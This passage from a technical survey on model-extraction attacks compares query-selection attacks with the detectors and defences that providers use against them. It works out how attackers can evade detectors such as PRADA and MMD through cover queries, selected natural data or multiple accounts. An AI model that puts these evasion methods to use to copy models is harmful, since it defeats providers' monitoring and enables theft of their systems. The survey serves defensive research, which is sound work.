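S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F(x) − G(x̂)‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt image, F is the victim, G is the second copy, and α sets the balance between the two parts. An alteration that changes the victim's answer may not survive the rebuilding, so F and G then disagree.

With 6,000 queries to a model that classifies small colour photographs, a generated query scored higher than a normal one 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 84.0% for photographs from another dataset and 80.9% for Papernot queries. These scores are too weak for judging single queries, because a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the photographs from the other dataset would also flag 44% of normal queries.

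### Difficulty and information

A detector that measures how hard queries are to classify would seem best suited to detecting active selection. *HODA* measures difficulty with snapshots of the victim model saved at successive stages of its training. A query's difficulty is the number of the last snapshot, counting from 0, at which the predicted label changed. If the first four snapshots label an image as a cat and all the later ones label it as a dog, its difficulty is 4. If every snapshot gives the image the same label, its difficulty is 0.

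HODA then makes a histogram of the difficulties of an account's queries and compares it with the histogram for normal users. It uses the Pearson distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two. Suppose that 70% of normal queries are easy, 20% are medium and 10% are hard. The distance would be 0.006 for an account with 65%, 25% and 10%, and 1.85 for an account with 20%, 30% and 50%.

An attacker who selects uncertain images should have a histogram skewed unusually far toward hard images. Someone who sends images of things the victim never learned to recognise should have one too, since the victim's labels for those images may keep changing throughout training. The provider therefore can't tell from an abnormal histogram whether the account chose its queries well or took them from an unsuitable source.

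Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, use a related measure to set the difficulty of a computational puzzle that users must solve before they can read an answer. Accounts whose queries reveal more get harder puzzles. The system raises no alarm, and an honest user whom it misjudges waits longer but still gets the answer.

To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider splits its training data into many parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the label. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any particular piece of training data and reveals little about it. The estimate uses the probability that random noise added to the vote counts would change the winner, which is at most

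½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where n* is the number of votes for the winning label, nᵢ the number for each other label, σ the size of the noise, and erfc a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from 0. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of practically zero. A vote of 130 to 120 gives 0.24. The method turns these probabilities into a privacy cost, which it adds up for each account.

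The provider compares an account's total cost with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries, and sets a puzzle whose intended solving time grows exponentially with the gap. To solve it, the user must find a string that, when added to the server's challenge and hashed, gives a number starting with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the server can check the answer by computing one hash.

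Dziedzic and colleagues report the costs separately for different ways of choosing queries. The table shows their results for a model that recognises house numbers. The "ordinary user" sends random images of house numbers, and the accuracy in that row is for a copy trained on the model's answers. The Knockoff attack sends unrelated photographs. Its random version picks them at random, while its adaptive version uses earlier answers to choose the next ones.

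| Source of the queries | Queries | Privacy cost per query | Time without puzzles (s) | Time with puzzles (s) | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 24,000 | 0.33 | 833 | 859 | 95.6% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 0.33 | 278 | 286 | 97.2% |
| Papernot | 24,000 | 0.37 | 833 | 6,424 | 26.0% |
| Knockoff, adaptive | 24,000 | 0.63 | 833 | 33,372 | 43.9% |
| Knockoff, random | 24,000 | 0.65 | 833 | 33,413 | 92.5% |
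| Generated images | 2,000,000 | 0.76 | 68,355 | 330,769 | 95.3% |

The delay from the puzzles depends on whether attackers use the wrong kind of image, not on how efficiently they choose images. Both versions of Knockoff took about 40 times as long with the puzzles, and the adaptive one took slightly less time than the random one. The same was true for digits and for small colour photographs. However, adaptive selection produced a much worse copy in these tests, so they are weak evidence of how much the puzzles would slow an attacker who selected well.

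MixMatch needed the fewest queries and produced the best copy, and the puzzles added only 3% to its time. Much of its advantage comes from unlabelled images that the provider never sees. The top row is as much of a problem for the defence, because an attacker who has enough real house numbers can send them at random, look exactly like the assumed ordinary user, and get a copy that is 95.6% accurate.

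The researchers argue that an attacker who wants to avoid the puzzles faces a conflict, because the queries with the lowest privacy cost are also the least informative. When they tested an attacker who chose the images on which the model was most certain, the privacy cost fell, and in most cases so did the copy's accuracy. This supports a trade-off between efficiency and exposure, but only a small one. Images from the victim's own domain differed so little in privacy cost that this attacker spent the same time on puzzles as the ordinary user. The privacy cost could therefore hardly distinguish informative queries from uninformative ones within that domain.

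The claim that ordinary users wait less than twice as long also depends on who counts as ordinary. The simulated user sent a random sample of typical images. A customer who sent only blurred or unusual house numbers would get more divided votes and harder puzzles.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Since a single extraction prompt can look ordinary, Liu and colleagues compare windows of 1,500 prompts with past benign traffic. They first pass each prompt through a sentence encoder, a network that places texts with similar meanings close together in a space of many dimensions. They then compute the same statistic that VarDetect uses, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch X of *m* prompts and a batch Y of *n* prompts, its squared value is estimated as

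MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs where i = j. The function k measures similarity, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same traffic, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.6 within the batches and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3.

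How fast k falls with distance affects what the test can detect, so Liu and colleagues average four versions of k with different widths, which they base on the typical distance between benign prompts. They compare each new window with 20 random batches of benign traffic and average the results. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for 1,000 pairs of benign batches.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the detector's rate was only 0.3%, probably because of averaging. Each score used to set the threshold comes from one pair of batches, while a new window's score is an average of 20 comparisons and so varies less. With only one comparison per window, the false-alarm rate rose to 5.3%.

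They tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack and benign queries, and adapted six other methods to the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far prompts lie from the centre of benign traffic, adjusted for how widely that traffic spreads in each direction. Pseudo-energy measures how far prompts lie from clusters of benign prompts. DATE uses a language model trained on benign text to score how unusual the wording is, and CAP measures how much of the encoder's space the prompts cover. The table gives the share of windows each method flagged for each proportion of attack queries.

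| Method | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
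| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. Loosening MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised its detection at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6% on five of the combinations, while false alarms rose from 0.0% to 1.6%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service that received 15 million prompts a day, enough to fill 10,000 windows, would have about 30 false alarms a day.

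Detection falls quickly in diluted traffic for a mathematical reason. Let A be the average similarity between two attack queries, B the average between two benign ones, and C the average between an attack query and a benign one. For a window made up entirely of attack queries, the expected value of MMD² is A + B − 2C. If only a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, this becomes

ρ²(A + B − 2C).

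With 10% attack queries, the signal is a hundredth of its full strength, and with 5% it is a four-hundredth. A larger window compensates because random variation between benign windows shrinks roughly in proportion to their size. If an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the provider therefore needs a window about four times as large. With only 100 prompts per window, MMD detected 1.2% of the windows containing 5% attack queries, no better than its false-alarm rate in some of the same tests.

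These results also depend on where the queries came from. The attack queries came from Wikipedia text, medical questions and a fixed template wrapped around reading-comprehension questions, while most of the benign queries came from datasets for the victim's own task, such as film reviews or news stories. The detector may so have responded mainly to a difference in subject matter or format. It has no access to the order of the queries or to the victim's answers, so an attacker who chose the most informative film reviews from a large collection would be detected only if those reviews differed from typical ones in meaning or style. Detection was weakest for some attacks whose text resembled the benign queries.

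The detector also needs a clean sample of benign traffic, which a provider may not have if someone is already extracting the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of the benign sample with attack queries, detection of windows with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the windows with 5% attack queries matched the contaminated sample, and the detector flagged only 0.3% of them, while flagging 62.7% of the windows that contained no attack queries.

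## Efficient selection from natural data

An attacker can save queries by collecting a large pool of real photographs or sentences, estimating which would most improve the substitute model, and sending only those. The attacker doesn't generate or alter any inputs, so each query is an ordinary photograph or sentence, at no fixed distance from the others. Only the selection is unusual, and the provider never sees the items the attacker left out.

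### Ranking a pool of public data

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, gave their simulated attacker no data from the victim's own field, only a pool of public data without labels. (Some of the same researchers later built VarDetect.) For image models, the pool held 120,000 small ImageNet photographs, and for text models about 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The victim returned only its most likely label. The attack has four steps:

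1. The attacker sends a random sample of the pool and trains a first substitute on the answers.
2. The substitute predicts class probabilities for every item still in the pool, which costs no queries.
3. The attacker applies a selection rule to these predictions to pick the next batch.
4. The attacker sends the batch, retrains the substitute from scratch on all the answers so far, and returns to step 2.

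The attacker had a budget of 20,000 queries and used 4,000 to check the substitute during training, 2,000 for the random start and 1,400 in each of ten rounds.

The simplest selection rule, uncertainty, picks the items with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the substitute's probability for class *j*. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The attacker would send the second item. This rule can waste queries by filling a batch with items that confuse the substitute in the same way.

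K-center selects for variety instead. It treats the substitute's probabilities for each item as a point, picks the item farthest from its nearest already-queried neighbour, counts that item as queried, and repeats until the batch is full. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker has queried two items, one that the substitute gives a 0% chance of belonging to the first class and one that it gives a 100% chance. K-center next picks an item near 50%, then items near 25% and 75%. The picks are regularly spaced, as in bisection, but in the substitute's predictions rather than in the photographs. There is therefore no reason to expect a provider that measures distances between photographs, as PRADA does, to detect the pattern. HODA measures how hard queries are to classify, which is more closely related to the predictions K-center uses.

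Attackers can also rank photographs by adversarial distance. They use the DeepFool algorithm to look for the smallest change to each photograph that makes their own substitute model relabel it. A photograph that needs only a tiny change lies near the decision boundary, so its label is informative. They then send the victim the original photograph, unlike the Papernot attacker, who sends images altered using the substitute. Pal and colleagues also used adversarial distance to make a shortlist and then K-center to remove near-repeats from it.

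### How many queries the ranking saves

The table compares K-center with random selection from the same pool. Each figure is the percentage of test inputs on which the substitute gave the same label as the victim. The last column gives this percentage for 100,000 queries of uniform noise.

| Victim model | Random, 10,000 queries | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 | Whole pool | Noise, 100,000 |
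|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 20.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 10.6 |
| Traffic signs | 67.7 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 93.7 | 45.5 |
| Short film reviews | 76.5 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 75.8 |
| Long film reviews | 71.7 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| News stories | 74.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 35.5 |

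Pal and colleagues report agreement between 61.52% and 98.18% across all their selection rules, using roughly 10% to 30% of the pool. Most of that agreement comes from the pool rather than the ranking. K-center added an average of 2.6 percentage points at 10,000 queries and 1.9 at 30,000. Replacing noise with randomly chosen photographs added far more and used a tenth of the queries.

K-center saved the most queries on digits, where 10,000 queries matched about 20,000 random ones. On traffic signs, 20,000 K-center queries did nearly as well as 30,000 random ones. On news stories, with 15,000 queries, K-center did slightly worse than random choice. These savings, at most half, are modest compared with those from bisection on a line.

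Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The random attacker's agreement on long film reviews fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the query budget grew from 15,000 to 20,000, although more data should not lower it. Selecting by uncertainty did worse than selecting at random in six of the fifteen image tests.

Confidence scores helped the attacker more than any selection rule did. When the victim model returned scores, 10,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 98.6% of digits, 77.3% of small photographs and 86.9% of traffic signs. With labels alone, the best selection rule needed about 30,000 queries to do as well. A provider can withhold the scores, but it can't tell from the queries how much an attacker is learning.

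### The attack that PRADA missed

Pal and colleagues ran PRADA against the Papernot attack and their own attack, ActiveThief, on the three image models. PRADA stopped the Papernot attacker after 210 queries on digits, 380 on small photographs and 710 on traffic signs. It raised no alarm against ActiveThief even after 30,000 queries. The distances between ActiveThief's queries stayed roughly normally distributed because the attacker sent only natural photographs.

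This did not make ActiveThief's substitutes less effective for fooling the victim. On traffic signs, the victim misclassified 84.8% of the test images altered using the Papernot substitute, compared with 93.3% to 93.8% for ActiveThief's. A substitute trained on randomly chosen photographs did just as well, at 93.4%.

Photographs of dogs and furniture are still unusual inputs for a digit classifier. VarDetect, which compares queries with the victim's training data, detected such photographs when they were sent to a clothing classifier, regardless of how the attacker chose them. ActiveThief therefore shows that an attacker can select queries actively without spacing them regularly, but it doesn't show that the attack would evade every detector.

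### Marich and Knockoff Nets

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) reduces the number of queries further by narrowing the pool in three stages. The attacker first keeps the items with the highest entropy. For variety, the attacker then groups these items by how their entropy would change if the item changed slightly, and keeps some from each group. Finally, the attacker finds the past queries on which the substitute most disagrees with the victim, and sends the victim the remaining candidates closest to those queries.

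In Marich's main results, the attacker used between 959 and 8,429 queries. With 1,863 images of handwritten letters, Marich produced a copy of a simple digit classifier that reached 73.98% accuracy. The best of five other selection methods, including random selection, reached 52.60% with the same number of queries. With 1,070 news stories, Marich's copy of a language model that sorts BBC News articles reached 87.01% accuracy, compared with 76.41% for the best alternative. These gains are much larger than K-center's in the ActiveThief tests.

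The low query counts are partly due to easy targets. When Marich used 8,429 ImageNet photographs to copy a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 56.11% accuracy, compared with the victim's 91.82%. ActiveThief used 10,000 photographs and reached about 62% to 64% agreement with a different CIFAR-10 model. The networks and measures differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that Marich can copy hard models with few queries.

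Karmakar and Basu say that one reason to use few queries is to avoid detection, since detectors catch queries that are badly crafted or very numerous. Their main experiments measure accuracy and fidelity and test privacy defences, but they don't include a detector, so they support only the claim about efficiency.

Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) is an older attack that sends natural photographs from outside the victim's field. According to *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), it uses reinforcement learning to pick the samples that most improve the substitute. It also relies on ImageNet's human-assigned category labels, which Pal and colleagues wanted to do without. Dziedzic and colleagues report that it usually needs 1,000 to 50,000 queries. The adaptive version produced poor copies in their tests, which shows that using earlier answers to choose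 queries does not guarantee efficiency.

### Sorting attacks by cost and visibility

Published attacks that use few queries are not always easier to detect than those that use many.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Queries | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line search on decision trees | Computed values | 108 to 9,615 for a whole tree | Alarm after 38 to 978 queries |
| Papernot | Altered images | 10,000 to 150,000 | PRADA alarm after 120 to 710 queries in two studies |
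| ActiveThief | Selected public photographs | 10,000 to 30,000 | No PRADA alarm after 30,000 |
| Data-free attacks | Generated images | 2 million to 20 million | Highest privacy cost of six query sources on house numbers |
| Random real data of the right kind | Unaltered images | 24,000 for house numbers | Same as the assumed ordinary customer |

Line search on decision trees takes few queries but is easy to detect. ActiveThief is query-efficient for an attack on neural networks, and PRADA doesn't detect it. Data-free attacks need many queries and are easy to detect. Random querying with suitable real data needs more queries than MixMatch but is hard to detect.

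The Papernot attack often serves as the standard example of an efficient but detectable attack. It reduces the number of natural images an attacker needs, but the range in the table, from Dziedzic and colleagues, shows that it usually takes more queries than attacks that send natural photographs. Much of the apparent link between efficiency and detectability is based on an attack that isn't especially efficient.

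In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real data to start with and trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images on which the substitute and the victim disagree. This is active selection, because every query depends on earlier answers, but it uses by far the most queries. Karmakar and Basu estimate that a generator needs almost a million queries before its images start to make sense. Dziedzic and colleagues give totals of 2 million queries for digits and house numbers and 20 million for CIFAR-10.

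Such attacks may not be worth the money. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov et al., 2023) estimates that labelling the whole CIFAR-10 dataset through Amazon's labelling service would cost $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At Amazon's 2016 rate of $0.0001 per prediction, the attack would have saved about $400.

The privacy costs and the scores from Xie and colleagues' detector both suggest that generated images stand out, but neither is a detection rate for a whole data-free attack.

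Attacks that use generated images don't always need so many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and sent the target model at most 45,000 of them. They report copies comparable to those from earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth of the queries. The attacker has no real images, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a great many. Images made to look like the objects the target classifies should also be harder to tell from customers' images, which would make the attack harder to detect.

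### Having the right data

Shafran and colleagues separated the benefit of choosing queries well from the benefit of having the right data. Their baseline attacker queried the victim with every example in a random sample of the victim's own training data. On CIFAR-10, using a tenth of the training set (5,000 images) produced a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and using half produced one with 92.09%, compared with the victim's 95.54%. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a tenth of the training data gave 77.85% and half gave 81.94%, compared with the victim's 83.64%.

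For comparison, the best selection rule in ActiveThief reached 78.4% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 photographs from outside the victim's field. The two studies used different networks and measures, and few attackers would have the victim's training data. Still, random querying is hard to call slow when 5,000 random images from the victim's field did about as well as the 30,000 that ActiveThief selected from outside it.

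Unrelated data helps mostly when the attacker has little other data. Adding queries from other sources improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

A simple example shows why an attacker can learn anything from unrelated queries. Suppose a model separates two classes along the line y = αx, and customers send only points where x lies between 20 and 80. Because the same line continues outside that range, an attacker can find α from two points anywhere. Now suppose the owner adds a different boundary on each side of the customers' range. An attacker who doesn't know where the range begins must estimate five numbers instead of one, which takes at least six points. With two extra boundaries on each side, the attacker needs at least ten points.

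Shafran and colleagues applied this idea to real models. When the victim model had low confidence in its answer to a query, a second model supplied a consistent but false one. With this defence, adding unrelated queries to the attacker's real data left the attack about as successful or less so in most tests. The effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences sent to the language model, because they resembled its real inputs. The defence works without flagging attackers, but it also gives false answers to honest customers whose unusual inputs leave the model unsure.

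### When the data come from the wrong source

A provider can also detect natural queries by their source. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, Atli and colleagues (2020) designed a defence specifically against attackers who send public photographs from outside the victim's field. The defence requires examples of such an attacker's data, which a provider may not have. VarDetect is meant to detect the same attackers and needs no examples of their data, but it depends on a well-chosen threshold.

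How well detection works in future depends on whether attackers keep using data from outside the victim model's field. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 49% used such data, while only 18% used data from the same field other than the victim's training data. They consider same-field data potentially the most threatening, because images of most things are now easy to collect. Detectors tested mainly on published attacks may therefore perform worse against an attacker who has collected images from the victim's field.

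Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that defences should not assume attackers' queries come from a different distribution at all. Large models train on broad public data, and an attacker may hold similarly broad data that suits the task. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the original model, *f*, with a version, *d*, that is meant to be harder to copy. They choose *d* to maximise

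U(f, d; P) − λ · U(s, f; Q)

where P is the distribution of customers' inputs, Q is the distribution of the attacker's inputs, and *s* is the copy that an attacker would train on the answers from *d*. U measures how closely two models agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to frustrating the attacker.

The provider doesn't know Q, so Cheng and colleagues use cropped, flipped and recoloured training images in its place. They train a simulated attacker on the outputs of *d*, then adjust *d* to stay close to *f* on real images while making the simulated attacker's copy worse. They repeat both steps many times, then deploy several such models and average their outputs.

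This avoids having to tell customers from attackers, but it can't fully protect the model from an attacker whose inputs match the customers'. If Q and P are the same, every answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training a copy. Shafran and colleagues likewise conclude that no defence can stop an attacker who can sample only from the victim's domain unless it also makes the answers worse for everyone.

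### Selected and random text under the same detector

Liu and colleagues report results for each attack separately, which shows how the source of the text affects detection. The table gives the percentage of 1,500-prompt windows that their MMD detector flagged when attack queries made up 5% or 10% of the window. Each of the last three rows is an average over four tasks. False-alarm rates were between 0% and 1.3%.

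| Attack queries | Benign queries | 5% attack | 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template | Similar questions without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions | Medical questions from real chatbot users | 46.7% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text selected to save queries (MeaeQ) | Film reviews, news, social media posts | 69.2% | 99.8% |
| Strings of random words | Film reviews, sentence pairs, questions | 82.5% | 100% |
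| Ordinary Wikipedia text | Film reviews, sentence pairs, questions | 18.0% | 78.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that template-based and domain-specific attacks are easier to detect than those that send broad Wikipedia text. This is clearly true of the template but less clear for the medical questions, which the detector caught in fewer than half the windows at 5%, with large differences between runs. The benign queries also differed between attacks, which may explain part of the difference in detection.

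The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because they cover the same four tasks. Neither attacker used the victim's answers to choose queries, but the detector detected random words more than four times as often as ordinary text at 5%.

The tests of MeaeQ and the ordinary Wikipedia attack have one task in common, classifying film review snippets as positive or negative. When attack queries made up 5% of each window, MMD flagged 94.7% of windows with MeaeQ's selected text and 52.7% of those with ordinary Wikipedia text. This may be because selection narrows the range of topics, which makes the attack queries more alike and raises the MMD score.

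The adapted version of PRADA gave the opposite result. When windows contained only attack queries, it flagged none of those with selected text and all of those with ordinary text. Mahalanobis distance flagged every window of both kinds, even when attack queries made up only 5% of the window. The same selection can therefore make an attack easier or harder to detect, depending on the detector. The false-alarm rates differed between the two tests, which suggests that the benign samples were not the same. Liu and colleagues also did not match the attacks by the quality of the copies they produced.

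In a direct test, two attackers would draw queries from the same pool, one selecting actively and the other at random. Both would stop when their copies reached the same quality, and the same detector would check both query streams. None of these studies ran such a test. VarDetect stopped its attackers too early for selection to matter, and the copies from adaptive and random Knockoff attacks differed too much in quality to compare fairly. Pal and colleagues write that PRADA's results were similar for their other selection rules, but they don't say whether those rules included random choice.

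Comparing the attackers at equal copy quality could change which one appears easier to detect. On digits, the random attacker needed about twice as many queries as the K-center attacker to reach the same agreement. Even if each photograph the K-center attacker selected looked slightly stranger than a random one, the detector would have had about twice as many photographs to examine from the random attacker.

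## Hiding among cover queries, and what it costs

An attacker whose useful queries form a pattern can mix them with cover queries, sent only to make the stream look ordinary. Most detectors score many queries together, so each cover query moves the score closer to a normal customer's. But each one also uses up part of the query budget that active selection was meant to save.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when more than a share τ of an account's queries look suspicious. A share *a* of the attacker's useful queries look suspicious, as does a share *b* of the cover queries, and the attacker sends *c* cover queries for each useful one. The overall share is (a + cb)/(1 + c), which stays below τ only if

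c > (a − τ)/(τ − b).

With a = 0.7, τ = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the attacker needs more than two cover queries for each useful one. If the cover is slightly worse, with b = 0.25, the attacker needs more than eight. If b is 0.3 or higher, no amount of cover is enough.

The attacker also has to weigh the added cover queries against the queries that active selection saves. If random querying needs *s* times as many queries for an equally good copy, cover queries are worth sending only while *c* is below *s* − 1. Bisection on a line took 10 queries instead of 2,047, so an attacker could add about 200 cover queries to each useful one and still send fewer than random querying needs. On the digit classifier that Pal and colleagues copied with ActiveThief, K-center selection roughly halved the number of queries, so a single cover query for each useful one would cancel that saving. An attacker who queries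 at random can do without cover queries only if the random queries themselves look ordinary.

### Cover for synthetic images

Juuti and colleagues estimated how many cover queries an attacker would need to evade PRADA, which checks whether the distances between an account's queries are close to normally distributed. Their simulated attacker knew the whole method, including the alarm threshold. Synthetic queries produce distances clustered around a few values, so the cover queries have to supply the other distances needed to approximate a normal distribution.

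| Victim model | Attack | Useful queries | Cover queries | Cover per useful query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 |
| Digits | Tramèr (line search) | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 |
| Traffic signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 |
| Traffic signs | Tramèr (line search) | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 |
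| Traffic signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 |

The overhead therefore ranges from about 300% to 1,000%. T-RND needed the least cover on both models, probably because it changes pixels by varying amounts, which spreads the distances between its queries more widely. It also made much better copies of the traffic-sign model than the Papernot attack did, so in this case the more efficient attack needed less cover.

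Juuti and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because they never generated the cover queries. They added suitable distances directly to PRADA's list and counted how many were needed to prevent an alarm. A real attacker would need images that the victim model assigns to the right class and that lie at the right distance from the images PRADA has stored.

The researchers tried to make such images and failed. Pure noise, and natural images with noise added, produced a second peak of distances well away from the first. Restricting the distances to a range around the mean didn't help, because the distances depended mostly on the starting image unless the noise obscured it. They also tried sending only images that kept the score above the threshold, but after about 50 images they had to search through thousands to find one more.

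The bound applies only to attackers who use synthetic images. ActiveThief's natural photographs needed no cover queries to evade PRADA, even after 30,000 queries. Padding the attack on the digit model raises its total from 1,600 queries to 15,874. At Amazon's 2016 price, the 14,274 extra queries would have cost only $1.43. The bigger drawbacks are that the attack takes longer and is easier to catch by counting queries.

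### Cover for bisection

Quiring and colleagues built a decision-tree monitor that raises an alarm when too many queries fall near the edges of the tree's leaves. An attacker who tried to evade it by sending 40 random cover queries for each extraction query copied less than half of the leaves on the Orange Juice data. This took 86,354 queries, 18 times as many as copying the whole tree without the defence. The result on the Carseats data was similar, with 17 times as many queries.

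Real records worked much better. An attacker who held half of the training data and sent five records from it for each extraction query copied 89% to 100% of the leaves on four of the trees, and 32% on the College data. With one record for each extraction query, the attacker copied only 12% to 30% of the leaves.

The formula above gives a similar answer. The alarm threshold is 0.3, and the average share of honest users' queries that fall near the edges never exceeded 0.2. If seven in ten extraction queries fall near the edges, an attacker who uses honest records as cover needs at most about four records for each extraction query. An attacker with only a tenth of the training data has records that miss many leaves, and recovered between 17% and 64% of the leaves when sending five records for each extraction query.

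But an attacker with half of the training data could train a reasonable tree without attacking a model. The same is true of other specialised classifiers. Good cover queries for them resemble customers' inputs, and the victim's answers to those inputs help train a copy, as they did for the house-number model that Dziedzic and colleagues tested. An attacker with enough good cover may therefore have little need for the conspicuous queries that the cover was meant to hide.

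### Paying with worse queries or more accounts

Attackers can also hide by choosing less conspicuous queries instead of adding cover queries. Liu and colleagues tested this with MeaeQ, an attack that selects Wikipedia text to use as queries. They used it to copy a classifier of film-review snippets, and made two variants that took their own MMD detector into account. The regularised variant penalised selections that raised the detector's score, and the projection variant favoured text closer to what the detector accepts as benign.

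| Attack | Windows flagged at 5% attack queries | Windows flagged at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| Regularised | 70.0% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Projection | 78.0% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

Both variants lost about nine points of accuracy. That is roughly a third of the original copy's advantage over guessing between positive and negative, which gives about 50%.

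It is less certain how much the variants reduced detection. If each setting used 50 windows, as in the paper's other tests, the detector flagged 42 windows for the original attack and 35 and 39 for the variants, and chance could explain part of the difference. In the paper's main tests, the detector flagged 94.7% of windows for the same attack on the same task, so results varied between runs by nearly as much as the variants changed them.

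The loss of accuracy may also come from using Wikipedia, where few sentences read like film reviews, so selecting ordinary-looking queries would leave the attacker with a small and repetitive set. An attacker with a large collection of real reviews might lose no accuracy. Liu and colleagues say that their test isn't exhaustive and that a stronger attacker could search a larger pool or paraphrase the queries.

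How much cover an attacker needs also depends on the surrounding benign traffic. MMD still flagged 59.0% of Liu and colleagues' mixed windows when there were 19 benign queries for each attack query. Khilar ran a version of the same test on weeks of real chat traffic, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. Replacing half of the attackers' prompts with natural ones cut detection from 56% of weeks to 8%. Real traffic changes from week to week, and a threshold that allows for those changes makes attacks easier to hide.

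Evading SEAT, the similar-pair detector by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), takes 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, according to Khilar. An attacker can split the same useful queries among those accounts, so evasion need not reduce query efficiency. Sixteen accounts are a serious obstacle if each needs its own verified identity and payment card, but a minor one if an email address is enough.

### What padding takes from the copy

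To measure how much worse a copy becomes when an attacker uses part of a fixed query budget for cover, which query counts don't show, Khilar trained a small language model on each simulated campaign and tested it. In distillation, the substitute model is usually called the student. Khilar's main student, SmolLM2-360M, has 360 million parameters and could solve only 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

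Khilar trained the student on questions and answers from MetaMathQA, a public maths dataset. In the padded version, Khilar replaced half of these pairs with ordinary prompts and their recorded replies from WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many percentage points the student gained on GSM8K.

| Queries | All maths | Half natural prompts | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
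| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 24% |

The natural prompts did not measurably improve the student's maths, so a padded campaign did about as well as a maths-only campaign half its size. As campaigns grow, padding removes a smaller share of the gain, but the loss stays between 2.8 and 3.8 points. This is roughly as expected if the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of useful queries. The gain rose by 8.4 points between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, so halving the useful queries should lower it by about 8.4 × log₁₀ 2 = 2.5 points at any size. By the same reasoning, nine cover queries for each useful one would reduce the gain from a 10,000-query campaign to the 7.5 points that 1,000 maths queries give.

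Cover queries were wasted here because people ask a general chatbot about everything, and only about 1.5% of ordinary prompts in the log fell in the region that Khilar's classifier marked as maths. By contrast, customers of a house-number classifier send house numbers, so cover queries that imitate theirs still help train the copy.

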